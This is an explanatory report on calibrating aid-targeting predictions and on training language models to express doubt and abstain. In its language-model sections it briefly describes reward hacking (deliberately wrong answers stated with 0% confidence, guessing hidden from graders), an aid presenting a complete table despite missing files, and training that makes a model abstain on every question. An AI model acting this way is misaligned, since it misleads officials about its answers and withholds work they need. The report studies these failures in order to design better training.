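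The analyst can calibrate each region separately so that the guarantee holds in each, but every region then needs its own sample. If 50 villages are split among four regions, each region has only 12 or 13, so the largest error in its sample sets the width of every interval there, and the true coverage varies by about 7 points. A ministry that can't afford a full sample everywhere should choose the regions where a wrong interval would do the most harm. Even a large sample does not guarantee coverage for any particular village.

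Widening an interval equally at both ends can also hide a bias. In the simple wealth map described earlier, estimates for a poor country were 6 points too high, and the 90% intervals contained only 81% of true scores. Moving each end outward by about 3 points would raise that to 90%, but nearly all the villages still outside their intervals would be poorer than the lower end. A ministry looking for poor villages should therefore correct the ends separately, adjusting the lower end by how far true scores fall below it and the upper end by how far they rise above it.

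### Calibrated wealth intervals for Africa

Pettersson and colleagues applied these methods to their wealth map of Africa. They divided the surveyed neighbourhoods into five parts, and in each round used three to train the model, one to calibrate it and one to test it. The parts were far enough apart that no satellite image overlapped two of them. Calibration raised the share of measured scores that fell within the model's 90% intervals from 79.5% to 90.0%.

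The calibrated intervals are wide. The model's predictions account for 75% of the variation in wealth (an R² of 0.75), near the top of the 0.56 to 0.76 range reported in eight recent papers. The typical error is still half as large as the typical difference between a neighbourhood's wealth and the average, because the square root of the remaining 25% is 0.5.

The median interval covers 28.7 points of the 100-point index. Centred on the average score, it would run from 18.1, typical of homes with basic floors and few durable goods, to 46.8, typical of homes with televisions and refrigerators. About 40% of the surveyed neighbourhoods fall in that range. Other wealth maps are no more accurate, so they would probably need intervals at least as wide, though most do not publish any.

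Officials often need only to know whether a neighbourhood is below a poverty line, and this question allows narrower margins. A poor neighbourhood can get the wrong label in only one way, when the bottom of its interval lies above the line. Pettersson and colleagues therefore set the correction for the bottom end using only calibration neighbourhoods that are truly poor. They set the correction for the top end using neighbourhoods that are truly above the line and that the corrected bottom end has not already cleared. They call this conformalized thresholding. For a poverty line at 20 points and a limit of 5% on each error, the methods compare as follows:

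| Method | Poor neighbourhoods labelled "above" | Other neighbourhoods labelled "below" | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point prediction | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Uncalibrated intervals | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Ordinary conformal intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Conformalized thresholding | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

The point prediction labels every neighbourhood but misses a fifth of the poor ones. Ordinary conformal intervals leave two-thirds of neighbourhoods undecided because they also account for errors that would not change the label. Conformalized thresholding lets the error rate rise to the permitted limit and labels twice as many neighbourhoods as the intervals do.

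The 5% limits apply to all poor and all other neighbourhoods, including those without an answer. About 7% of the definite labels are wrong (5.0 divided by 69.3). A buyer should ask for both figures.

The method also needs at least 19 poor neighbourhoods in the calibration sample to limit the chance of missing one to 5%. If a quarter of neighbourhoods are poor, a random sample of 50 will contain about 12 poor ones, and the strictest limit they can support is one in 13, or about 8%. The ministry would need to sample around 100 neighbourhoods to be fairly sure of finding 19 poor ones.

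### Exclude, pay or survey

Pettersson and colleagues also built an aid procedure, SAFE, in which each label leads to an action. The ministry first decides what share of eligible neighbourhoods it is willing to leave out by mistake. Within that limit, it excludes neighbourhoods clearly above the line. It pays those clearly below the line without a visit, surveys the rest, and pays any that turn out to be eligible.

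To choose how certain the model must be before the ministry pays without a visit, the analyst tries 101 settings on the calibration sample and keeps the one that leaves the most money for each recipient. A stricter setting means spending more on surveys, while a looser one sends more aid to neighbourhoods that don't qualify. The limit on wrongful exclusion is the same for every setting.

In an invented country, 250 of 1,000 neighbourhoods are eligible, the budget is 100,000 and a survey costs 100 per neighbourhood. The model excludes 450 neighbourhoods, of which 12 are in fact eligible. That leaves 550:

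| What the ministry does with the 550 | Cost of surveys | Neighbourhoods paid | Aid for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays them all | 0 | 550 | 182 |
| Surveys them all | 55,000 | 238 | 189 |
| Pays the clearest 100 and surveys 450 | 45,000 | 258 | 213 |

Under the mixed policy, the ministry pays 20 ineligible neighbourhoods but saves 10,000 on surveys. Without a model, dividing the money equally among all 1,000 neighbourhoods would give each 100. If the ministry knew which neighbourhoods were eligible, each eligible one would get 400.

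Pettersson and colleagues simulated the procedure in 17 countries with household surveys completed after 2020. For each country, they used a model trained only on other countries and treated the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods as eligible. At every permitted exclusion rate they tested, from 0 to 30%, SAFE delivered more aid per recipient on average than paying everyone, surveying everyone or using ordinary conformal intervals.

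The simulated budget makes this result more likely. It is exactly enough to survey every neighbourhood, so a ministry that did so would have nothing left to pay out. Under these terms, surveying every neighbourhood beats paying every neighbourhood only if the ministry accepts leaving out more than a quarter of the eligible ones.

With ten times the budget, the invented country could survey every neighbourhood and still pay 3,600 to each of the 250 eligible ones. If it used the model as well as possible, it would survey all 550 remaining neighbourhoods and pay 3,971 to each of the 238 eligible ones it found. That is 10% more for each, but about half of the gain comes from leaving out 12 eligible neighbourhoods. A ministry gains less from skipping surveys when they are cheap relative to the aid.

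The procedure also treats a neighbourhood just above the line the same as a rich one, although a mistaken payment to the first does some good. It does not choose among households within a neighbourhood, and it depends on a calibration sample that matches the place and time of use. Pettersson and colleagues have not established the coverage of their published map for 2021, because its grid cells differ from the older survey sites used for calibration. They advise programmes to budget for a small, recent calibration survey in each region and to repeat it as conditions change.

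### When local measurements are few or missing

A ministry that can't measure anything locally has other options, but each of them replaces measurement with an assumption.

| Option | What it uses | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Local calibration | A random sample of local cases with measured outcomes | New cases are exchangeable with the sample |
| Reweighting | Measured cases from elsewhere and local inputs such as images | The same inputs lead to the same outcomes in both places, and every kind of local case also occurs elsewhere |
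| Borrowed calibration | Measured cases from a neighbouring country or an earlier year | The aid's errors are as large here as there |
| Wider safety margin | Any calibration, plus an allowance for shift | Someone knows how much worse the errors could be |
| The model's own guesses used as true values | Local inputs only | Outcome frequencies have not changed and the inputs have changed only a little |

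Doula (2026) proves in *Conformal Calibration Transfer* that some such assumption is unavoidable. Without measured outcomes from the place of use, any method that guarantees 90% coverage under all circumstances must sometimes be nearly useless. If the labels are "poor" and "not poor", it must in the worst case answer "could be either" for about four villages in five.

Reweighting gives more influence to the borrowed cases that resemble local ones. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) tested reweighting on models that predict the properties of possible drugs, using new molecules unlike those in the calibration data. The table shows the average gap between intended and actual coverage, in percentage points, for three of the paper's five datasets.

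| What the model predicts | No correction | Common reweighting method | Their reweighting method | Their method, answering for half the molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Activity against HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Entry into the brain | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |

The common method worked well for toxicity but made matters worse for HIV. Abstaining on the half of the molecules with the fewest counterparts in the calibration data helped every time, but a gap of 21 points remained in the last row. A ministry without local outcomes could not tell which row matched its own situation.

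Reweighting can also reduce the effective size of a large sample. If 20 of 500 borrowed villages carry half the total weight, the 500 provide only about as much information as 77 equally weighted ones.

Borrowed calibration is most plausible when only the instrument has changed. If a new satellite replaces an old one and both have photographed the same villages, Doula's method uses the paired images to learn how to translate old images into new ones. Villages surveyed in the past can then serve as calibration cases for the new satellite. The method also measures how much the model's uncertainty differs between translated and real images, and adds that difference to the coverage target. If the difference is 4 points, the analyst calibrates for 94% coverage instead of 90%. If it is more than 10 points, no setting can guarantee 90%. The method assumes that any remaining mismatch shows up in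 the model's own uncertainty, which is doubtful for a model that stays confident under cloud.

Safety margins chosen without local outcomes can be too small or too large. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, altered photographs of ten kinds of object and aimed for 80% coverage. In a test with moderate changes, calibrating on the original photographs gave 52% coverage, and treating the model's own guesses as true gave 49%. A more cautious version replaced the least certain guesses with random labels and reached 91%, but it listed an average of 3.8 possible objects per photograph. With true labels, 2.3 were enough. In the hardest test on handwritten digits, the cautious version reached only 53%.

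The strongest evidence for local measurement comes from genetics. In *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design*, Malekpouri and Lotfi (2026) calibrated a model that predicts how well a gene-editing enzyme will cut at a chosen place in the DNA. When they applied it to other enzymes and other human cells, its 90% intervals contained the true value only 1% to 51% of the time. Recalibrating with 50 measurements from each new setting brought that back to between 89.9% and 90.6%.

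Reweighting corrects for differences in inputs, so it could not have helped in the two largest of these settings, where about 95% of the DNA targets were the same as in the original data and only the outcomes had changed. The inputs did differ in some of the other settings, but the paper reports no reweighting results for them, so it doesn't show that reweighting always fails. The 50 laboratory cases were also easier to sample than cases spread across a country, because collecting them required no road travel and they were not clustered. Restoring coverage doesn't guarantee narrow intervals, and the new ones may have been too wide to be useful.

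Local labels also helped in studies of other tasks. Mehrtens and colleagues used 1,000 local images to restore the coverage of a tumour-detection model in new hospitals. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, studied models that assign probabilities to a fixed list of options. When they changed how often each option was correct, a correction without labels reduced one model's calibration error by 2 to 3 points on the two datasets where that model was worst calibrated. Recalibration with labelled cases reduced the error far more.

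A ministry should therefore sample local villages at random, even if it can reach only 20. With 20, coverage will average about 90%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, which compares well with most of the label-free results above. The ministry can also reweight borrowed data first and then correct the resulting intervals with the local sample, and the guarantee depends only on that correction.

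A small sample cannot support every guarantee, however. A ministry might want to guarantee that at most 10% of the villages on a payment list are ineligible. Malekpouri and Lotfi show that with 50 calibration cases and 2,000 candidate villages, the standard conformal method for this guarantee cannot certify a list shorter than 393 villages. Certifying a single village would require 19,999 calibration cases.

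### Abstention in the least documented places

Abstaining when the evidence is weak can disadvantage people whom surveys have already neglected, because the evidence about them is often the weakest. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can widen existing gaps. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism for small subgroups and adds that researchers usually check fairness only for broad categories. If officials withhold aid when the model abstains, a district can lose its payments because no survey team ever visited it.

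Abstention can make the remaining answers worse for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found on five datasets that answering fewer cases raised average accuracy but could widen the differences between groups, and sometimes lowered a group's accuracy. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) found that as a model predicting medical costs answered for fewer people, its predictions improved for women, who were the majority in the data, and got worse for men.

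The earlier example of metal and thatched roofs shows how this happens. The model labels metal-roofed villages "not poor" with 80% confidence and thatched ones "poor" with 70% confidence. Both figures are right in the countries that supplied its training data. With 400 metal-roofed and 600 thatched villages, the model is 74% accurate there, and abstaining whenever its confidence is below 75% raises accuracy to 80%. In the country where a charity has handed out metal roofs, only 40% of the "not poor" labels are correct, and overall accuracy is 58% with the same mix of villages. The same abstention rule lowers it to 40%, because the rule removes the "poor" labels, which are still 70% correct, and keeps the more confident "not poor" labels, most of which are wrong.

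A ministry should therefore calibrate an aid on local data before letting it abstain. It should also compare the aid's answer rates and error rates across regions and groups.

Once the aid's confidence is right, forcing it to answer everywhere would not help the least documented places, because it would replace a visible gap with hidden errors, such as the fifth of poor neighbourhoods that the point prediction missed. Abstaining is fairer if it reliably leads to a measurement. The places that need a visit are not always the most remote. Pettersson and colleagues mapped SAFE's decisions and found that direct payments were most common in poorer rural areas, while surveys were frequent in and around cities and in some rural pockets.

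### Who pays, how long it takes and what happens without a survey

The follow-up money should be in the programme's budget before the aid goes into use. A national statistics office is unlikely to find the money later, since most of those that answered the UN's 2025 questionnaire had just lost funding. In the invented country, the surveys take 45,000 of the 100,000, which reduces every recipient's payment. Finding each of the 158 eligible neighbourhoods by survey costs about 285, more than the 213 that each then receives. The ministry might reasonably prefer to skip the surveys and pay all 550 neighbourhoods 182 each, especially if it can't trust the survey teams to arrive on time. The calibration sample costs much less, at 5,000 for 50 neighbourhoods.

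Delay also harms families in undecided neighbourhoods, so each abstention should come with a deadline, for example six weeks, and a named office responsible for the visit. If the programme pays monthly, it can pay these neighbourhoods provisionally until the survey is done, or pay arrears to those that qualify, though arrears help a family less if it has already sold its animals to buy food.

Sometimes fighting, floods or lack of money make a survey impossible. The ministry then needs a fallback rule, and should write it before knowing which districts the rule will affect. It can use the cost-loss rule to set one. If leaving out an eligible neighbourhood does four times as much harm as paying an ineligible one, the ministry should pay whenever the chance of eligibility exceeds 20%.

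In the invented country, 158 of the 450 undecided neighbourhoods (35%) are eligible, so the fallback is to pay all 450. The ministry would have to estimate that share from its calibration sample. Of 50 sampled neighbourhoods, about 22 would be undecided and about eight of those eligible, which is compatible with a true share from 20% to 57%, and even the low end reaches the 20% threshold for payment. If the share were clearly below 20%, the fallback would be to withhold payment and prioritise those neighbourhoods for the next survey.

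The ministry should reserve part of its survey budget for random visits across the whole country, including places where the aid's confidence is high, and use them as next year's calibration sample. Follow-up visits can't serve this purpose because they take place only where the aid's confidence was low. Errors found there are little guide to errors in the neighbourhoods that the aid excluded with high confidence, where mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed.

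## Training a language model to signal doubt honestly

Local calibration corrects a confidence figure that an aid already gives. A language model usually doesn't give one, and when an official asks for it, the model's training may have made the figure unreliable. Developers can train a model to state its doubt or to abstain, but they first have to stop rewarding it for guessing.

### Why ordinary grading teaches guessing

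Most tests give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for not answering. If the model has a 10% chance of naming a district's child death rate correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and not answering earns nothing. Guessing never loses points, so a model trained for the highest score should always guess.

Developers use the same grading in reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from different Wikipedia paragraphs. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 40% to 63%. On six other question sets, its accuracy hardly changed, but the calibration error of its stated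 confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

The remedy is to take points away for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses m points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering earns on average:

q − m(1 − q)

This is above zero only when q is greater than m/(1 + m). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. To get a chosen threshold t, the developer sets the penalty to t/(1 − t). In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating such a confidence target in test instructions. Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 produces a threshold of 67%.

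This is another form of the cost-loss rule. If a correct figure saves an official one hour and a wrong one takes three hours to fix, the penalty should be 3.

In an invented test of 100 questions, a model has a 90% chance of being right on 40 well-documented questions and a 20% chance on the other 60. On average it would score:

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
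|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 48 | 52 | 48 | −108 |
| The 40 well-documented ones | 36 | 4 | 36 | 24 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes the middle row the best choice, but only for a model that can distinguish the 40 questions from the 60. A model that can't must assign every question the same 48% chance of a right answer, and should abstain on all of them. Training therefore has to improve the model's estimate of its chance of being right as well as its willingness to abstain.

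### Rewarding an accurate probability

One way to do this is to have the model state a probability with each answer and to score both. Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If the model states a probability p, its reward is:

- 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer
- −p² for a wrong answer

This is the ordinary point for a right answer minus the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. If the true chance of being right is q, the ordinary point is worth q on average, and the average Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), as in the measles example. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

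average reward = q² − (p − q)²

The second term is zero only when p equals q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then q², which increases with that chance, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, a model with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.16 on average if it states 40%, but loses 0.09 on average if it states 90%.

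The RLCR model trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, modified so that a third included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third lacked one and a third lacked both. It was 62% accurate, almost the same as a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its calibration error was 0.03 rather than 0.37. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a probability reduced its error only to 0.34, so a ministry shouldn't expect much from adding such a request to its prompts.

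The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared several reward functions in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a similar modified version of HotpotQA.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
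| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers plus a logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can most easily get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Doubling the Brier score's weight has a milder version of this effect. If q is the chance that the model's answer is right, an honest answer then gets an average reward of q(2q − 1), which is negative when q is below 50%, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets zero. The model therefore gave up most often on hard questions, sometimes answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

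An official who wants the aid to abstain below 50% confidence might not mind if the model gives up on a question, but one who wants its best guess, marked "30%", would never see that guess. In a data-sparse state, the model would probably give up on many of the local questions.

Several rewards give a model its best expected score when it reports its confidence honestly, but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. In nearly all the tests by Tan and colleagues, a reward that was harsher on overconfidence produced a less overconfident model. This might suit a ministry for which false reassurance is the worse error. On one set of mathematics problems, however, the model trained with the most cautious reward answered only 33% of easy questions correctly, compared with 51% for RLCR.

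### Training a model to follow a confidence target

In a second approach, the user writes a confidence target, such as 75%, into the question, and the model either answers or abstains instead of stating a percentage. The developer trains the model on many targets, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer at target t.

An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed because the model behaved much the same whatever confidence target it was given. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a routine step in training. For each group of responses to the same question, the usual algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

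If a group consists of two wrong answers and two abstentions, each wrong answer scores −1 with a target of 50% and −9 with a target of 90%. After the subtraction and division, the wrong answers become −1 and the abstentions become +1 in both cases, so training pushes the model towards abstention equally hard whichever target the user set. The same happens in any group with only two different scores. In groups with all three outcomes, the final scores still depend somewhat on the target, but these groups were rare and became rarer as training went on.

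The researchers' method, RLEC, leaves out the division. In the example, wrong answers then score −0.5 for the lower target and −4.5 for the higher one. But the penalty now grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so a few questions with very high targets can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all the scores for a target t by (1 − t)ᵇ. Because this scales right answers, wrong answers and abstentions equally, the threshold stays at t. The exponent b rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the differences between targets are large at first and the penalties are moderate later.

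He and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested it on eight benchmarks. When they raised the target from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still about nine points short of the target.

RLEC also allows finer control than RLCR. The RLCR model that He and colleagues tested stated its confidence only in tenths, so a user could not distinguish answers at 85% from answers at 90%. On competition mathematics, RLEC followed targets set one percentage point apart, including targets up to 95% that had not occurred in training. RLEC came closer to its targets than RLCR in models with 30 billion and 4 billion parameters, but its overall score was better only in the larger model and slightly worse in the smaller one.

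### A separate answer selector

Both approaches require retraining the model, which a ministry that rents a commercial model usually can't do. An answer selector is a second model that reads a question and a proposed answer, estimates the chance that the answer is right, and withholds the answer if that chance is too low.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares a selector with reinforcement learning, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained the selector on 8,000 proposed answers, each marked right or wrong, to 2,000 quiz questions from the TriviaQA collection, then calibrated it on 500 further questions. They tested all methods at thresholds of 65% and 85%, on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, a different collection for which they did no new training or calibration.

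| Method | TriviaQA, answer rate | TriviaQA, wrong answers | NQ-Open, answer rate | NQ-Open, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Original model's own check, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

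On TriviaQA, the selector accepted more answers than the model's own calibrated check, and fewer of them were wrong. On NQ-Open it still did better than the check, but after penalties for errors it scored below a model that always abstains. Some of those errors were correct answers that the automatic grader rejected because they were not on its list. A review of 150 responses found 40 such cases. Correcting them still did not give the selector a clear advantage over always abstaining on NQ-Open.

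The results for reinforcement learning were inconclusive. The researchers ran each version three times, and different changes helped in different runs. They used only 504 training questions per run, compared with 30,000 for RLEC. They also kept the penalties moderate throughout training, whereas RLEC makes them moderate only at the end. When He and colleagues used moderate penalties throughout, RLEC failed to distinguish targets. The study is therefore good evidence for selectors on a small budget but weak evidence against training the model itself.

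Damani and colleagues also tested a separate checker. It was nearly as well calibrated as RLCR, with an error of 0.07 against 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.24 against 0.21 on other kinds of question. Because a selector needs only the question and the answer, a ministry could in principle train one on an open model and use it to check a commercial model's answers. Neither study tried this, and the extra check makes every answer slower and more expensive.

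### Does learned doubt carry over?

An aid for a data-sparse state will have to handle countries, languages and topics that were rare or absent in its training. Models trained with the methods described earlier all did worse on unfamiliar material, but usually still did better than models that weren't trained to signal doubt.

The table below also includes CARE, a method from *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026). CARE compares a model's confidence across many questions at once. For a given limit on errors, it finds the confidence level above which the answers in the batch stay within that limit. It then rewards the model for right answers above that level and wrong answers below it.

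| Method and training questions | Measure | Similar questions | Other kinds of question | Other kinds, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA | Calibration error | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| RLCR, mathematics | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| CARE, HotpotQA | Share answerable with at most 5% errors | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| CARE, mathematics | Share answerable with at most 5% errors | 42% | 16% | 0% |

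CARE's 24% is about double RLCR's 12% in the same test. But with a smaller Gemma model trained on HotpotQA, CARE reached 5% on other kinds of question, while RLCR reached 8%. Getting these shares also requires setting the cut-off using known correct answers, which in a new country means collecting a local calibration sample.

Averages over several benchmarks hide the result that matters most here. For each benchmark, He and colleagues measured how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the target, averaged over targets from 0 to 0.9. These are the shortfalls of the 4-billion-parameter model, in percentage points:

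| Questions | Similar ones in training? | Ordinary training | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | Yes | 25.8 | 9.0 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | No | 17.5 | 15.7 |
| Specialist knowledge (AA-Omniscience) | No | 29.2 | 25.9 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA Verified) | No | 38.9 | 38.1 |

An official's question about a remote district most resembles the last row. When the researchers made the model answer every question, it got only about 5% of the obscure facts right, so it should have abstained on nearly all of them at most targets. Training it to follow a target hardly changed the shortfall. The 30-billion-parameter model did little better, and both models scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. RLEC thus taught doubt least effectively for facts that appear once or never in the training text, where a model needs it most.

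*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers taught a small model to abstain using only mathematics problems, then tested it on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions from fields such as medicine, history and geography, many of which have no reliable answer. Their measure rewards abstaining on the right questions and penalises unnecessary abstentions, and a perfect score is 1. The model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.68 as they instructed it to be more careful. A comparable model without this training scored 0.59.

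The two results may differ because the evidence for doubt is sometimes in the text the model is given and sometimes only inside the model. Many AbstentionBench questions leave out a necessary detail, and a careful reader can see the gap. In the modified HotpotQA questions, the model can likewise detect that a paragraph is missing. A question about a district's death rate is well formed, so the model can detect a doubtful answer only if its internal processing differs between recalling a figure and inventing one. If this explanation is right, training to signal doubt should transfer better to an aid that works from documents, which can detect that a search found nothing relevant, than to one that answers from memory.

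In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied 25 open models that give a probability for each option in a list. Outside English, the models' accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, but their confidence fell by only 1.8. For each model, the researchers found the confidence threshold at which accepted answers were 95% accurate in English. With the same threshold, accuracy was 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate among accepted answers roughly doubled.

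Some of what models learn about expressing doubt carries over to other languages. Du and colleagues retrained three base models, using a proper scoring rule to reward accurate probabilities. For two Qwen models, training in English alone cut the extra overconfidence in other languages by about half or more. For Gemma 4, the improvement was clearly larger than chance only when the training data also included the other languages.

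How well a model's ability to signal doubt transfers probably depends on how similar the new setting is to the one it was trained on. *Shared Doubt* (2026) tested probes, small programs that estimate from a model's internal calculations whether its answer is right, on languages absent from the probes' training. The most distant language was consistently the hardest, and calibration carried over best where the model was about equally accurate in both languages. If the same is true of countries, a model that learned to signal doubt on British statistics will do so poorly on Nigerian ones, because the models in the NaijaFacts test were less than half as accurate on Nigeria.

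None of these studies tested how well models trained to signal doubt do so on questions about data-sparse states. Swahili and Tamil questions translated from English benchmarks test how a model handles the language, but not whether it signals doubt when it lacks information about a Tanzanian district. Until someone runs that test, a ministry should not assume that a developer's calibration results apply to its own country.

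A ministry can fix part of the language problem itself. With 200 labelled examples in the language of use, Du and colleagues could set a new threshold that gave 94.7% accuracy on average. The drawback is a lower answer rate, which for 95% accuracy was 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) also found 100 to 200 examples per language sufficient, in tests on African-language text. But the examples must come from the cases on which officials will use the aid. When the researchers calibrated on one official part of a dataset and tested on another, a guarantee meant to hold in 90% of cases held in only 80% for Moroccan Arabic.

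### A training set for data-sparse states

A better training set would ask about under-documented places and include questions that have no answer. National statistical offices would have to help build it, because only they can confirm that a figure was never measured. An outside developer who finds nothing online can't tell an unmeasured figure from an unpublished one. The set would need at least four kinds of question:

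| Example | State of the evidence | Response to reward |
|---|---|---|
| How many people did the 2024 census count in Morobe province? | Published | 997,545, with the year and source |
| How many births did a certain district register last year? | The office has the figure but hasn't published it | Abstention, or an estimate with an accurate probability |
| How many people live in Kano today? | Nobody has counted since 2006 | No current count, and a dated projection if one exists |
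| What was Papua New Guinea's population in 2021? | Official figures conflict | The rival figures and who produced them |

The developer has to decide in advance how to score the third kind. Tan and colleagues note that a model could answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with confidence near 0%. Either convention can work, but the first is clearer for officials. Mixing the two in a training set would penalise the same behaviour on one question and reward it on the next.

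For an aid that works from documents, the developer can follow the design of the modified HotpotQA. Each question would come with pages from survey reports, but some sets of pages would lack the relevant table or have one for another year instead. The model would then have to detect that its search had failed. It would be reasonable to start by withholding the necessary page from a third of the questions, because if nearly all of them were unanswerable, the model could score well by always abstaining.

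Two thousand questions would be enough to begin with, judging by the selector in the study by Terven and colleagues. If an official needs ten minutes to write and verify each one, the full set would take about 330 hours, or two months of one person's work. If several countries shared the work, the burden on each office would be small. The questions should draw on many reports, since 2,000 figures from one survey would mostly teach the model about that survey.

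People should write or translate the questions, because machine-translated questions would make the aid look readier than it is. On one reading test, Du and colleagues found that models were 15 points less accurate in Tamil than in English when humans had translated the questions, but only 6 points less accurate when a language model had. The graders also need a tolerance for each figure, because a model that is penalized for rounding 997,545 to "about a million" will learn to express doubt about answers that were good enough.

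Finally, the developer should hold out whole countries for testing, as in the coverage audit. The statistical offices should keep the test answers unpublished as long as they can. Once the answers are online, the next model may memorise them, and the test would then no longer show whether it signals doubt when it lacks the answer.

### Side effects

Training with a reward for abstention can produce a model that always abstains. Arora and colleagues gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error and a value in between for a safe fallback such as abstaining. This is the penalty scheme on a different scale, with the fallback's value as the threshold. In a maze game, standard algorithms soon produced a policy that always took the fallback when its value was 0.3 or more. At 0.1, the policy almost never took it. A small language model trained on mathematics with a fallback value of 0.4 also came to abstain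 every time.

The collapse reinforces itself because once nearly every response in training is an abstention, there are hardly any successes left to reward, and nothing in training encourages the model to answer again. Arora and colleagues solved this by giving successes more weight as they became rarer. With their method, the same small model answered 21% of problems correctly and abstained on 58%. On competition mathematics, a larger model's error rate fell from 79% to 9%, while its success rate fell by about 3 percentage points.

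The risk is greater for questions about data-sparse states. In the maze, standard training worked only while the fallback was worth less than the model's current success rate. If a model that gets a quarter of Nigerian statistics right were trained with a threshold of 75%, its success rate would start far below the value of the fallback, and it might stop giving even the figures it has.

Training a model in one language can make it less accurate in another. When Du and colleagues trained a Qwen model in English to judge whether a passage was relevant to a question, its accuracy on the same task in Tamil fell from 94% to 67%, while its English accuracy hardly changed. An aid that searches documents depends on this skill, so the developer should retest the model in every language after each round of training.

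Penalties could also train a model not to report a problem. Arora and colleagues point out that a model can guess without showing it in its written reasoning. If graders penalize every "I am not sure" in the reasoning, the model may stop writing the phrase but keep guessing.

Graders can also accidentally reward an aid for failing to report missing data. For example, an aid asked to compare 40 districts might find no file for three of them and still produce a table that looks complete. A grader who checks only the table gives no credit for admitting the gap, so some training tasks should deliberately omit files and award points for saying which ones are missing.

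## Wording uncertainty so that officials use it

A well-calibrated figure helps only if the official understands it and acts on it. Suppose an aid puts the risk of a food shortage at 25%, but the briefing note says "a shortage is unlikely". In the food-storage example the decision threshold was 20%, so the official should store food. But an official who reads that a shortage is unlikely would probably not spend 2 million to prepare for one.

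### Words, numbers and colours

Intelligence agencies faced this problem long before AI. In 1951, US analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Agencies have since given each likelihood term a numerical range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has done the same.

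| Term | US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost (or virtually) certain | 95–99% | 95% or more | 99–100% |
| Very (or highly) likely | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even, "realistic possibility" or "about as likely as not" | 45–55% | 40–50% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% |
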